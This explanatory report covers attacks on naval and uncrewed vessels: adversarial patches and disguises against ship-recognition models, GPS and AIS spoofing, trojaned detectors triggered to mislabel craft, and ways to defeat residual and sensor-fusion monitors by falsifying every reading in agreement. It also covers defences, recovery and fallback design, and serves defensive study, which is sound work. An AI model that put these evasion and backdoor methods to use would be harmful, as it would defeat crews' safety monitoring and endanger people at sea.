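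None of 420 attempts made the detector label a hostile craft as a harmless one. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.7 per cent, but Reifschneider reused the same few dozen images, so the uncertainty is greater. He cites earlier work in which patches caused cars to be labelled as buses in over 90 per cent of trials, both digital and physical. His result therefore doesn't show that such relabelling is impossible at sea.

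A boat hidden from the camera still appears on radar, so software can raise an alarm when radar detects a boat that the camera doesn't. This check doesn't catch an attack that gets the boat labeled as harmless, because the camera and radar both still detect a boat.

The tests also covered only fairly close views. Reifschneider attacked only vessels whose image was at least 32 pixels on its shorter side. With a wide-angle camera like the one in the earlier trigger calculation, a boat standing three metres above the water reaches that size at about 155 metres. At 40 knots it would cover that distance in under eight seconds. A zoom lens would extend the range but also give the detector a better view of the boat.

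*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) reports a similar problem with overhead images of large ships. The patches lowered detection, but their success rate stayed relatively low because a patch covers so little of a ship. The study did not include printed patches either.

### Disguised vessels

Disguise requires no knowledge of the model. The University of Texas Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian army trucks painted with zebra stripes meant to confuse recognition models. Todd Humphreys of the lab says a model may fail to recognise these trucks because its training data is unlikely to include striped ones. The stripes show that an army thinks the idea is worth trying, but they are not evidence of how often it works.

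Navies have considered similar measures. A 2022 U.S. Naval Institute opinion article proposed that a few well-placed patches of paint might defeat a recognition model, though the markings would have to cover the whole ship to work against overhead cameras. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory is using coated panels to research camouflage that would make naval platforms harder for advanced surveillance systems to detect.

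Tricks that mislead sensors can become less effective once the other side has seen them. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues at RAND added corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong echo, to vehicles in radar images. A detector's accuracy score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56.

Disguised boats have already been used in attacks. Reifschneider cites confirmed cases in which Houthi forces used fishing boats as camouflage, and others in which boats carried dummies that could make them look crewed. In the second half of his study, he assumed that a disguise had fooled the camera and tested whether the boat's movement would reveal the disguise.

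His software compared the camera's label with the boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how fast its distance from the port shrinks. A boat moving at speed v, at an angle θ from the direct line to the port, closes at v cos θ, so one making 20 knots at 45 degrees closes at about 14 knots. Reifschneider used a week of AIS records from the US coast to set limits for each type of vessel, then joined simulated attack runs to the recorded approaches of harmless vessels.

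The closing-rate check worked well against direct attacks. It flagged 94 to 95 per cent of boats posing as recreational craft that began their run within four nautical miles at 15 or 20 knots, while the speed check flagged about 12 per cent. At 30 knots, both checks caught at least 96 per cent. Slanting approaches were harder to catch, and on one the two checks together flagged 27 per cent. A boat that stays below both limits needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, which gives the defenders more time to inspect it. But if the boat turns towards the port late, they may have a minute or less after the alarm.

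Together, the two checks raised false alarms on 37 of 757 harmless approaches, or 4.9 per cent. For recreational craft the figure was 31 of 253, or 12.3 per cent. At that rate, a port with 200 recreational approaches a day would get about 25 false alarms a day from these craft. Real attacks are rare, so nearly all the alarms would concern innocent boats, and guards might start to ignore them.

These results compare methods and don't predict performance in a real attack. AIS records stood in for radar, the simulated boats changed speed instantly, and each radar track was already matched to the right camera image. Reifschneider did not test the camera on a disguised boat, so the study can't show how often a disguise would work.

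The limits would also need changing for a warship under way. A destroyer steaming at 15 knots towards an anchored yacht closes on it at 15 knots, which is over the study's limit for recreational craft even though the yacht hasn't moved. The software would have to separate the other vessel's movement from the ship's own.

### False positions and identities

An attacker can also mislead the navigation layer by radio. A GPS receiver works out its position from the travel times of satellite signals, and an error of one microsecond changes a calculated distance by 300 metres. The signals are very faint when they reach the sea, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

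In June 2017, a ship's master off the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that his GPS placed him at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. Press reports said that at least 20 ships had the same problem, and the US Maritime Administration issued a warning about GPS interference. C4ADS, an American research group, later linked Russia to suspected spoofing that affected 1,311 civilian vessels between 2016 and 2018. Warships can use encrypted military signals, which are much harder to imitate, but an enemy can still jam them.

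A small, gradual GPS error is more dangerous than one that places a ship at an airport, because it is less obvious. In 2013, with the owner's permission, Humphreys and a University of Texas team sent false GPS signals to the 65-metre yacht White Rose of Drachs in the Mediterranean. Her crew corrected for a drift that wasn't happening, and the yacht left her planned course while the chart showed her following it. A USV's path planner could make the same correction.

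False identities are easier to send, because AIS has no built-in way to verify who is broadcasting. An attacker can invent a ship, give a real one a false name or simply switch the transmitter off. Walter and colleagues tested false AIS and radar contacts on data from Bauza, adding them directly to the system instead of transmitting them. With one false contact, the ordinary models had an average squared error of 0.51, and a system that cross-checked the sensors reduced it to zero.

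Cross-checking helped much less against several false contacts at once, possibly because some of the false radar and AIS contacts appeared to confirm each other. With three false contacts, the error was 0.51, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary models. With five, it was 0.44, compared with 0.62. Walter and colleagues write that the defence improves as false contacts increase, but their figures support this only from three to five.

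### What a trojan adds

A planted trojan gives the attacker more control over the model's mistake than a patch does. A patch has to counteract what a clean model has learned about boats, whereas a trojaned model has already been trained to respond to the trigger. Chan and colleagues' trojans hid or relabelled most of the objects beside the trigger, while Reifschneider's patches hid at most 29 per cent of craft and never produced a harmless label. The tests used different images and rules, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, of the two errors, a harmless label on a hostile craft is the one a simple radar check would miss.

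One trojan could also affect every vessel that runs the same model. But distance and glare interfere with a visual trigger as they do with an adversarial patch, and neither the trigger nor the patch changes the radar picture. A trojan's advantage is therefore greatest against a craft that relies on its camera alone.

An attacker who plants a trojan has to start early, possibly years ahead, and can't be sure that it will last. Someone who deceives the sensors with a boat, some paint or a transmitter can prepare much later, adapt to the ship they meet and try again if the first attempt fails. An enemy who only wants to stop a USV or send it off course would usually do better with false signals or a disguised boat. A trojan makes more sense for an enemy who needs a whole fleet to misidentify one kind of ship on the same day.

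## Detecting an attack while the ship is under way

A crew can't see malware or a model trojan, so they have to notice its effects. A computer may send messages its job doesn't require, or a gauge reading may not match the ship's motion. The radar may show a boat that doesn't appear on camera, or an AI model may suddenly report far more contacts than usual. Each sign reveals only some attacks, and an ordinary fault can also cause nearly all of them.

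### Unexpected software and network traffic

The simplest software check is to calculate a short code, called a hash, from each program file on the ship and compare it with a list of approved hashes. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different hash, so the check catches programs that someone has added or altered. It misses malware that was already inside an approved release, because the hash on the list was calculated from the infected file.

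Network monitoring tracks what programs do. Machinery and sensor networks should be easier to monitor than office networks, since they carry the same few kinds of message between the same computers every day. Wright (2024) points out in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* that sensor data should go only to a few known destinations, so a message to anywhere else deserves attention. These networks are becoming harder to monitor as ships share more data with each other and with the shore.

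Older monitoring software compares traffic with fixed rules. Cichocki, in *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity*, writes that such rules often work poorly with the unusual traffic and old protocols on ships. He describes machine-learning systems that learn a ship's normal traffic and flag departures from it, such as an odd sequence of commands to the ballast controls or malware trying to contact its author over the satellite link. His main example is a commercial product, so his description is better evidence of what its maker intends it to do than of how well it works.

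People could not check every security event on a ship by hand. The satellite communications company Marlink counted 9 billion security events on 1,998 vessels in the second half of 2024, according to Cichocki. That averages about 24,500 events per vessel per day, or 17 a minute, and most of them are presumably harmless.

If malware is already active while the system is learning what is normal, the system will treat the malware's traffic as normal. Cichocki also notes a shortage of maritime data to learn from, so a rare but legitimate event, such as a test of the emergency steering, might set off an alarm. Malware can also lie dormant for months. Wright explains that it may activate only on a certain date, at a certain position or under a certain combination of engine conditions. A model trojan may never show up in network traffic, because the model sends its wrong labels over the usual connection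 in the usual format.

### Machinery readings that contradict physics

Engineers can also check whether the ship's readings make physical sense together. The basic method is a residual test:

r = y − ŷ, with an alarm if |r| > τ

Here y is the measured value, ŷ is the value a model predicts from other readings, and r is the difference between them, called the residual. The threshold τ has to allow for ordinary scatter. If normal residuals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a threshold of 3σ flags about 0.27 per cent of normal readings. At one check a second, a single instrument would raise about ten false alarms an hour. A threshold of 5σ cuts this to about one every 20 days but misses more of the smaller attacks.

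Take a ship that makes 15 knots and burns 1,000 kilograms of fuel an hour when its propeller shaft turns at 100 revolutions a minute (rpm). The figures are invented, but they follow a rule of thumb for many ships: speed through the water rises roughly in proportion to shaft speed n, and fuel flow rises with its cube. The model's predictions are therefore

speed = 15 × (n/100) and fuel flow = 1,000 × (n/100)³

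Suppose the alarm thresholds are 1 knot and 100 kilograms an hour, and malware raises the real shaft speed to 120 rpm to wear out the engine. The ship then makes 18 knots and burns 1,728 kilograms of fuel an hour. The test's result depends on how many readings the malware falsifies.

| Falsified readings | Shaft speed shown | Fuel flow shown | Ship speed shown | Fuel residual | Speed residual | Alarm? |
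|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 rpm | 1,728 kg/h | 18 knots | 0 | 0 | No, but the gauge shows the high shaft speed |
| Shaft speed | 100 rpm | 1,728 kg/h | 18 knots | 728 | 3 | Yes |
| Shaft speed and fuel flow | 100 rpm | 1,000 kg/h | 18 knots | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| All three | 100 rpm | 1,000 kg/h | 15 knots | 0 | 0 | No |

If only the shaft reading is false, the fuel flow and the ship's speed both point to 120 rpm, and an engineer can work out which instrument is wrong. If the fuel reading is false too, the two false readings agree and the correct speed reading looks wrong, so the engineer might replace the only working sensor.

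An attacker can defeat the test by altering all three readings so that they agree. Stuxnet used false readings in this way, and Wright warns that similar methods could overcome the safety features that keep a ship's engine or a radar's antenna motor from running too fast.

The defence is to include a measurement the malware can't reach. A satellite receiver with no connection to the machinery network would still show 18 knots, which is 3 knots more than the model predicts. This comparison is less exact, because the receiver measures speed over the seabed and the model predicts speed through the water. Where currents reach 2 knots, the threshold might have to be 2.5 knots. That would still catch the rise to 120 rpm but miss a rise to 110, which adds only 1.5 knots. A sailor could also measure the shaft's rotation directly by holding a tachometer against it. Extra displays don't help if they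 all take their data from the same controller.

An attacker can also stay below the thresholds. At 103 rpm the ship burns about 1,093 kilograms of fuel an hour and makes 15.45 knots, so neither residual sets off an alarm. Slow changes are also hard to catch because weed and barnacles on the hull gradually make a ship burn more fuel at the same speed. Engineers have to update the model from time to time to account for this, and each update could build a little of the attacker's change into the model.

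The equipment's own self-tests don't close this gap. International rules require a ship's integrated bridge to sound an alarm when one of its subsystems fails. But a sensor that gives poor data hasn't failed in this sense, and Wright explains that built-in tests will generally miss it.

### Sensors that contradict each other

The ship's picture of its surroundings can be checked in a similar way, by comparing data from different sensors. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans* describes AI as particularly vulnerable to attack when it relies on a single kind of input, such as camera images. Many designs for uncrewed vessels already combine sensors to improve accuracy. The system in *NavEYE* (2026), for example, first matches radar tracks with AIS reports, then matches the combined tracks with objects in the camera image.

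Walter and colleagues used this kind of fusion as a defence against attack in their 2025 study. They built and tested it with data that Bauza had collected off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Three recognition models, for the camera, radar and AIS, find contacts and give each one a score between 0 and 1.
2. The software checks whether the other sensors also show a contact where they should.
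3. It checks whether the positions agree. A matrix converts a place on the radar display into a place in the camera image, and the software allows for some error in the conversion.
4. It compares the length and width that a vessel broadcasts over AIS with the size of its radar echo. An attacker who sends out a tanker's identity from the position of a buoy could pass the first two checks but should fail this one.

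Each check then raises or lowers the contact's score:

C = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃

C₀ is the original score, s is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and the designer chooses each δ. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a contact starts at 0.7 and each δ is 0.2, failing all three checks lowers its score to 0.1, while passing all three raises it to the maximum of 1. The system shows the new score to the remote operator and leaves the contact on the display.

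Walter and colleagues measured the average squared error of the scores, counting a real contact as 1 and a false one as 0.

| Test | Ordinary models | With fusion | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | None tested |
| Altered pixels | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Patch that creates a false contact | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (training on examples of patches) |

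Fusion worked best against the patch, which fooled only the camera model. No radar or AIS contact matched the phantom object, so its score fell to zero. Altered pixels were harder to counter because that attack targeted the radar and AIS models together. The phantoms' average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.54, still above the models' normal cut-off of 0.3 for reporting a contact.

Compressing the image did better in that test, with an average score of 0.33, because compression removes fine detail, including much of the attacker's pattern. But its results varied more from scene to scene. Compression can also erase distant boats, which look small on camera. Other researchers have designed attacks that survive compression.

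Part of the problem seems to be that the system combines the camera, radar and AIS displays into one image before the models examine them. An intruder who can alter that image can therefore alter all the evidence at once. The shaft-speed test has the same weakness, because one attacker controls every reading. Walter and colleagues report that fusion reduced the error from spoofing by 100 per cent, but this figure applies only to a single false radio contact. Fusion helped much less against several.

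All of these attacks created false contacts, so the study doesn't show how well fusion would reveal a boat that an attacker had hidden. It didn't test a trojaned model either. Walter and colleagues expect fusion to expose a trigger that makes a buoy look like a tanker, because the radar echo would be too small for a tanker. That seems likely but still needs to be tested.

A warship may also encounter real boats that only one of its sensors can detect. A small fibreglass boat with its AIS switched off may return a weak radar echo, and it could be hostile. The checks might then lower the score of a real threat, which is a good reason to keep the contact on the display.

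The extra checks raised the average processing time from about 0.10 to 0.28 seconds. A boat closing at 30 knots moves less than three metres in the extra time. Walter and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow the system much further by flooding it with contacts, but they left the study of that attack for later work.

### AI outputs outside their normal range

Software can also monitor the AI's output, including how many contacts it reports, how high their scores are, how often it changes a label and how long it takes to answer. The trojan that floods a detector with false objects would show up in two of these measures, because it increases the number of contacts and slows the computer down. A boat's type doesn't change, so the software should also raise an alarm if a boat's label switches from "patrol boat" to "fishing boat" as it approaches.

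A single mistake made with high confidence is much harder to catch. If a trojaned model labels one hostile craft "fishing boat" with a confidence score of 0.9, the output looks like thousands of correct ones. Comparing the label with the craft's movement, as Reifschneider did, can expose some of these mistakes.

The normal range also changes with the surroundings. Sixty contacts would be strange in the middle of the Pacific but routine off Singapore. Wright makes a similar point about monitoring sensors. The training data need to cover day and night, calm and rough seas, and both empty and crowded displays. Limits wide enough for every situation would miss many attacks, so the software has to adjust them to where the ship is and what it is doing.

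### Telling sabotage from an ordinary fault

An alarm seldom identifies the cause of a problem. Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 show how much an ordinary fault can look like an attack.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy's preliminary finding was that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Officials didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command.

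In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side and rode over its deck. Saronic, which makes the Corsair, made one of the boats, and its rival BlackSea made the other. In video Reuters obtained, the moving boat appeared to continue on its course after the impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025).

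Reuters revealed the collision in August. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and their separate autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The Pentagon didn't explain the pause, and L3Harris defended its product.

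Nothing in these accounts points to sabotage. The explanation is plausible, although it comes from one anonymous source. But an intruder with access to the controls could also start an engine at a dangerous moment or stop one boat in the path of another. To rule that out, investigators would need to know which computer sent the command, whose login it used and whether the boat's software matched the approved copy. They could also try to reproduce the fault on a clean system. Even then, the records might look the same whether an operator made a mistake or an intruder used that operator's stolen password.

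Faults are far more common than attacks, so a fault is usually the better first guess. But a navy that never investigates further will miss attacks disguised as faults.

A commercial case from 2026 shows how long uncertainty over a suspected attack can last, even with a crew aboard. gCaptain's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) reports that the gas tanker Vivit Africa LNG was approaching Italy in early September when its crew lost access to some of its control systems and suspected a cyberattack. The Italian Coast Guard said that the master had reported a malfunction in the cargo monitoring systems, and that the cause couldn't be identified. The ship waited off the coast, then headed back towards Spain without unloading. The investigation was still open on 18 September.

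How a fault develops can help identify its cause. Wright recommends checking whether a sensor deteriorated suddenly or gradually, whether it is recovering, and which frequencies in its signal have changed. In his experiments, electromagnetic interference aimed at a ship's heading sensor made the radar picture jitter and swing, so a technician who examined only the radar could have blamed the wrong equipment. Water splashed on a weather sensor produced maximum wind readings on a calm day.

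Wright reports that his methods detected such problems reliably, but identifying the cause is harder because the software needs examples of each kind of damage. Malware can also imitate ageing, for instance by disabling a camera's pixels a few at a time. Comparing the camera's output with that of other sensors, and checking the instructions the camera has received, may show which of the two is responsible.

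### The time available in combat

A radar 25 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at five metres when it is about 30 kilometres away, because the Earth's curve hides it until then. The missile then reaches the ship in about 43 seconds at 700 metres a second, or about 100 seconds at 300 metres a second.

Automatic checks can work within those limits. A residual test that runs once a second and waits for five bad readings in a row, to reduce false alarms, takes about five seconds to raise an alarm. The faster missile covers 3.5 kilometres in that time, but the crew still has most of its warning time. Sudden changes are easier to catch than slow ones. Test teams have worked inside American weapon systems for weeks without the operators noticing.

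Finding the cause takes far longer. Investigators spent four days aboard the VL Prosperity collecting evidence. According to CBS News, investigators typically analyse such data later and compare the attackers' methods with those of known groups. Quinton DuBose, the former Coast Guard cyber official, told the network that identifying an attacker can take weeks or months. Officials were still examining how the breach had happened when Bloomberg reported on it on 5 October, 59 days after the date Iranian media gave for the attack.

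A crew in combat needs to know which instruments it can trust, but doesn't need to know who the attacker is. It may have to act on an alarm before it knows whether a fault or an enemy caused it. A slower threat gives the crew more time to check. A boat closing at 30 knots from six nautical miles away takes 12 minutes to arrive, so a lookout could check whether the camera system labeled it correctly, and an engineer could measure the shaft speed by hand.

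### Craft with nobody aboard

On a USV, nobody can make those checks by hand, and malware may have changed the data before it reaches the remote operator. Wright considers uncrewed vessels even less able to recognise a degraded sensor than an inexperienced sailor with some theoretical training.

Designers can replace some of what the crew would have done. They could put a second sensor on the shaft, with its own battery and small computer, and send its readings over a separate radio link. The operator would then have one measurement that didn't pass through the main computers. The extra link costs money, though, and gives an attacker another possible way in.

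Remote supervision also depends on how many people are watching and whether they can stay in contact with the vessel. Control stations ashore monitored HD Hyundai and Anduril's vessel in real time during its trial off California, The Maritime Executive reports. That was a short trial near the coast, whereas in war one operator might have to supervise several craft and an enemy could jam the link. In July 2025, the second drone boat struck before the officials on hand had fixed the first.

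A fleet of identical USVs provides a kind of evidence that a single ship can't. If one craft stalls while the others carry on, a broken part is a likely cause. If they all stall at the same moment, investigators should look for a shared flaw, a bad signal or an attack. To tell these apart, they need the records stored on each craft, which they could lose if it sinks or the enemy captures it. A USV can transmit its records while under way, but this uses radio capacity and may reveal its position.

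## Containing an attack and continuing to fight

Suppose a false shaft-speed reading sets off an alarm on a destroyer escorting a carrier. The crew has to stop the attack from spreading while keeping the ship moving and defended. A full response has six steps: isolate the affected part, switch to a backup, enter a fallback state if no backup works, reload trusted software, check it, and return the part to service. If a missile is 43 seconds away, the crew may have time for only the first two steps and have to leave the rest until afterwards.

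### Separating the networks

A crew can quickly isolate part of a ship only if the builders divided the ship's networks beforehand. *Cyber resilience of ships* (2022), usually known as UR E26, describes how to do this on civil ships. Its publisher, IACS, is an association of classification societies, which check ships against technical standards.

UR E26 groups a ship's computers into security zones, separated by firewalls or similar barriers that let only approved kinds of traffic through. Navigation and communication systems can't share a zone with machinery, and safety systems need a zone with its own physical network equipment. Passenger, office and crew-welfare networks normally count as untrusted and have to be physically separate from the rest. On a ship built this way, a worm like Conficker could spread through the email computers but would have no easy path to the rudder.

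The crew also needs a simple way to cut a zone off, such as a marked switch or a cable they can unplug. The computers in that zone must keep doing their main job once it is cut off, so the designers have to list what data each zone takes from the others. On a warship, the combat system takes pitch and roll from the navigation layer. A crew that isolated the navigation zone might stop the malware but spoil the guns' aim, unless the combat system had its own motion sensor. IACS requires a paper copy of the response plan in case the crew can't open the electronic one.

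Offshore Technology reports that NACOS Marine, which makes ship navigation and automation systems, designs its radar to keep working after the crew disconnects it from the network. The ship would then lose the automatic transfer of routes from the chart station. This is the maker's description, not an independent test.

Barriers between zones do not stop malware that is already inside the zone it targets. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues (2024), in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, cite attacks that entered through a system's local network and spread along its internal wiring without having to cross such a barrier. Navies are also asking for bridges where fewer sailors run more systems from one station. An intruder who takes over that station gains control of more systems than they would from an old single-purpose console.

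UR E26 leaves the decision to isolate a zone to people. Intrusion-detection software may raise an alarm, but it must not take protective action that could affect the system it is monitoring. This prevents a false alarm from stopping an engine. On a USV, however, the operator makes that decision over a radio link that the intruder may also be using. If the operator cuts the link, the craft must run without an operator until some rule triggers reconnection.

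### Local controls and limits on the AI

After isolating the central computers, a crew can run the machinery from the controls beside it. IACS requires these local controls, including their screens and buttons, to work independently of the main system. Inspectors check this by disconnecting the local controls from every network and then operating them. NACOS Marine's automation system runs its core logic on programmable logic controllers, so separate panels can still operate individual processes if all the central computers fail.

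Local control won't help if the malware is inside the local controller, as Stuxnet was. The crew would then have to bypass the controller and move the valve or rudder by hand, if the equipment allows it.

Engineers can also limit what the AI may command. Mertoguno and colleagues suggest dividing a ship's work into modes, each with a list of allowed operations. In their example, a ship in steaming mode can't drop anchor, a ship in port mode can't exceed 5 knots, and nobody can rewrite a controller's software outside maintenance mode. If malware took over the AI and ordered the anchor dropped while the ship was steaming at 15 knots, the controller would reject the order.

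Limits can also be numerical. If the AI asks for a rudder angle u and the limit is L degrees either way, the controller can apply

u′ = max(−L, min(L, u))

With L set at 15, a request for 35 degrees would produce only 15. This check should run as conventional software on a separate computer, so that a fault in the AI can't remove it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also recommends conventional software for recovery actions, because engineers already have good methods for testing it.

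These limits stop only commands that are dangerous in themselves. A 10-degree turn is harmless in open water, but beside a tanker it could cause a collision. Strict limits would also prevent the hard turn that might save the ship from a torpedo. Someone therefore needs the authority to lift the limits, which makes that person's login a target for attackers.

### Why two backups can fail together

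Suppose a ship has two backup steering computers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing when the crew needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent.

Real backups often share causes of failure, such as a power supply or a software bug. The beta-factor model, a standard method in reliability engineering, assumes that a fraction β of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables both. If p is the chance that one backup fails, the chance of losing both is approximately

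P ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.5, this gives 0.025 + 0.025², or about 2.6 per cent, which is ten times the figure for independent failures. The next table keeps p at 0.05 and adds a third backup.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that two backups both fail | Chance that three backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
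| 1 | 5% | 5% |

When half the failures have a common cause, a third backup makes almost no difference. Cutting that share to a tenth of failures reduces the risk by nearly three-quarters, without any extra equipment.

An attack on identical software pushes β towards 1, because every copy has the same flaw. Mertoguno and colleagues explain that redundancy has worked well against random faults, but a cyberattack can force faults in many components at once. A hijacked controller may also give no sign of failure, so nothing prompts the system to switch to the backup. A fixed 5 per cent is too generous to the defender, because a method that works once may work on every copy, every time, until the navy fixes the flaw.

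The US Navy's Resilient Hull, Mechanical, and Electrical Security (RHIMES) project aimed to solve this problem. *A New Defense for Navy Ships* (Office of Naval Research, 2015) described the project while it was in development. It was meant to protect the controllers for steering, engines, electric power, firefighting and other machinery. Most such controllers have backups with the same core programming. RHIMES would give each controller a slightly different program that does the same job, so an attacker would need a different method for each. Rear Admiral Mat Winter, then chief of naval research, said the purpose was "to enable us to fight through a cyber attack".

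The announcement gave no test results, so it is evidence of what the Navy wanted and not of what RHIMES achieved. More is public about a related design from the same office. Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues (2019), in *A physics-based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS*, presented a system called BFT++, and Ryan Craven was also the official who explained RHIMES in 2015. The 2024 account by Mertoguno and colleagues describes how one version works:

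1. Two controllers run different versions of the same program and receive each input at once. A third receives the inputs a few cycles late, through a queue.
2. A malicious input may hijack one of the first two controllers, but it should crash the other, because the code is arranged differently in memory.
3. The crashed controller misses its next output, which reveals the attack.
4. The system empties the queue before the malicious input reaches the third controller, then uses that controller to restore the other two.

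The machinery has to coast in the meantime, so the method depends on timing:

T_crash ≤ D × T_sc ≤ T_d − T_r

T_crash is the time from the attack to the crash, D is the number of places in the queue, and T_sc is the length of one control cycle. T_d is how long the machinery can safely go without control, and T_r is how long recovery takes. In an invented example, a pump can safely go without control for 1 second, recovery takes 0.6 seconds, and a control cycle lasts 0.05 seconds. A queue of four places then delays each input by 0.2 seconds. If the crash shows within 0.15 seconds, the condition holds, because the delay is longer than that and shorter than the 0.4 seconds left after allowing for recovery. If recovery took 0.9 seconds, only 0.1 seconds would be left, which is less than the time to the crash, so no queue length would work.

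This method suits heavy machinery because it changes speed slowly. It is less suited to the computers that run a ship's AI, which can take minutes to restart. Mertoguno and colleagues report that BFT++ withstood a hacking contest sponsored by the US Navy. The result is encouraging, but it was reported by the system's developers, and a contest is a weak substitute for an attack by a hostile state with months to prepare.

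Different programs can still have the same weakness. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Varied code also doesn't protect against false sensor data, because even versions that work correctly will produce wrong answers from it. It also doesn't stop an intruder who uses a stolen password to send valid commands.

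For AI models, the training data matters as much as the code. Two recognition models with different designs could learn the same trojan from the same poisoned images. A more independent backup would use images from another source or a different kind of sensor. Such diversity is expensive, and the navy would have to test and patch each additional version separately when it may already be slow to update one.

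### When the fallback state helps the attacker

If no backup is trustworthy, the system enters a fallback state. UR E26 calls this a "minimal risk condition" and describes it as "a stable, stopped condition", though handing over control also counts. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on road vehicles, notes that the remaining risk in such a condition may still be unacceptable. A ship that stops within range of enemy missiles is a clear example.

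Walter and colleagues explain that a craft that loses its satellite link can drift with the wind and tide until the link returns, which delays its work, or continue unsupervised and risk a collision. Bauza's AI followed a more flexible rule, continuing the mission if the camera showed no contact and otherwise stopping the craft until the operators reconnected.

That is a sensible rule for peacetime trials, but an enemy could use it to stop the craft without damaging it. They would have to jam the link and put something in front of the camera, such as a fishing boat, a buoy or a trigger that makes a trojaned model report an object that isn't there. The craft would then wait until the jamming stopped. If its task was to follow a submarine, waiting would itself be a mission kill. This is an inference from the published rule, not a test result.

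In busy waters, jamming might be enough. Suppose contacts come into the camera's view at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one appears during six hours of jamming is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 per cent. A craft without power would drift 12 nautical miles in that time in a 2-knot current, perhaps towards rocks or the enemy.

The rule can also fail in the opposite way if a patch or a trojan hides a real vessel, because the AI detects nothing and continues towards it. Making the AI more sensitive would reduce this risk but make the craft easier to stop with false contacts.

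Responses milder than stopping or turning back would give the attacker less advantage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists a temporary change of course and reduced speed as alternatives to halting or returning to the starting point. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a vessel whose AI responds to an alarm by choosing one of a set of approved paths. Every path stays on water and keeps a minimum distance from hazards, and an operator can override the choice. An enemy would find this harder to predict than an automatic stop. But the AI relies on a single forward camera and chooses only once for each alarm, so a false image at the right moment could still mislead it.

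A fallback state can apply to only part of the vessel. An armed USV could lock its weapons after an alarm but keep steering and reporting. The right response also depends on where the craft is. A commander might want it to stop in a crowded harbour but keep going in a battle, even at some risk of collision. IACS accepts that the minimal risk condition may vary with the surroundings and the stage of the voyage. If a person makes these choices before the craft sails, they aren't left to a corrupted AI.

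Automatic recovery creates a similar weakness. Mertoguno and colleagues warn that an attacker could repeatedly crash the BFT++ controllers, so that the system spends its time recovering. Their answer is a filter that blocks any input that has already caused a crash. This should stop an exact repeat, but an attacker with several different inputs could still cause several crashes.

### Restoring software and returning to service

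Restoration removes the malware instead of working around it. ABS's *Maritime Cybersecurity* lists the recovery measures in UR E26: a recovery plan, the ability to back up and restore, and a controlled way to shut down, reset, roll back and restart. A careful crew might use them in this order:

1. Copy the computer's records and memory, because a restart can destroy evidence.
2. Close the route the attacker used.
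3. Erase the computer and reload it from a copy that malware can't alter.
4. Compare the reloaded files with the approved hashes.
5. Test the computer while it is still disconnected.
6. Reconnect it and watch its behaviour.

The second step is easy to skip when the ship needs the computer urgently. If a reload takes 20 minutes and the attacker regains access 10 minutes after each reconnection, the computer would work only a third of the time.

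The backup may be infected too. If malware lay dormant for three months and the ship keeps backups for one month, every copy contains it. An original disc from the supplier avoids this problem but lacks later patches and may contain the flaw that let the attacker in.

Restoring an AI model is harder still, because reloading the approved file does not help if that file already contains a trojan. The navy would have to use an older model, use one trained on separate data, or operate without one. A destroyer's crew can identify contacts by eye and radar while it waits for a replacement, but a USV that loses its recognition model may have to slow down and rely on radar and AIS.

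Some designs restore software without waiting for anyone to detect an attack. Mertoguno and colleagues describe a method called YOLO, for "You Only Live Once", which restarts a controller at regular intervals from memory that malware can't rewrite. An intruder loses control at each restart, and the program's layout changes so that the same attack may not work again. Developers have demonstrated YOLO on a car engine controller, a drone and a missile launcher. YOLO needs no extra controllers, but it protects less predictably than BFT++ and doesn't preserve the controller's earlier state.

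There is little public guidance on when a recovered vessel can resume work. For road vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites a European Union rule that a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that whatever triggered it is gone. The paper finds the rest of the procedure largely unspecified. Ships have the same problem, and a self-check is poor evidence when the computer running it may still be infected.

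A separate computer could feed recorded sensor data to the restored planner and compare its commands with those it gave before the attack. The planner could then return in stages, first giving advice while a person steers and later controlling the rudder again. The replay test would catch many faults, but not a trojan whose trigger was missing from the recording.

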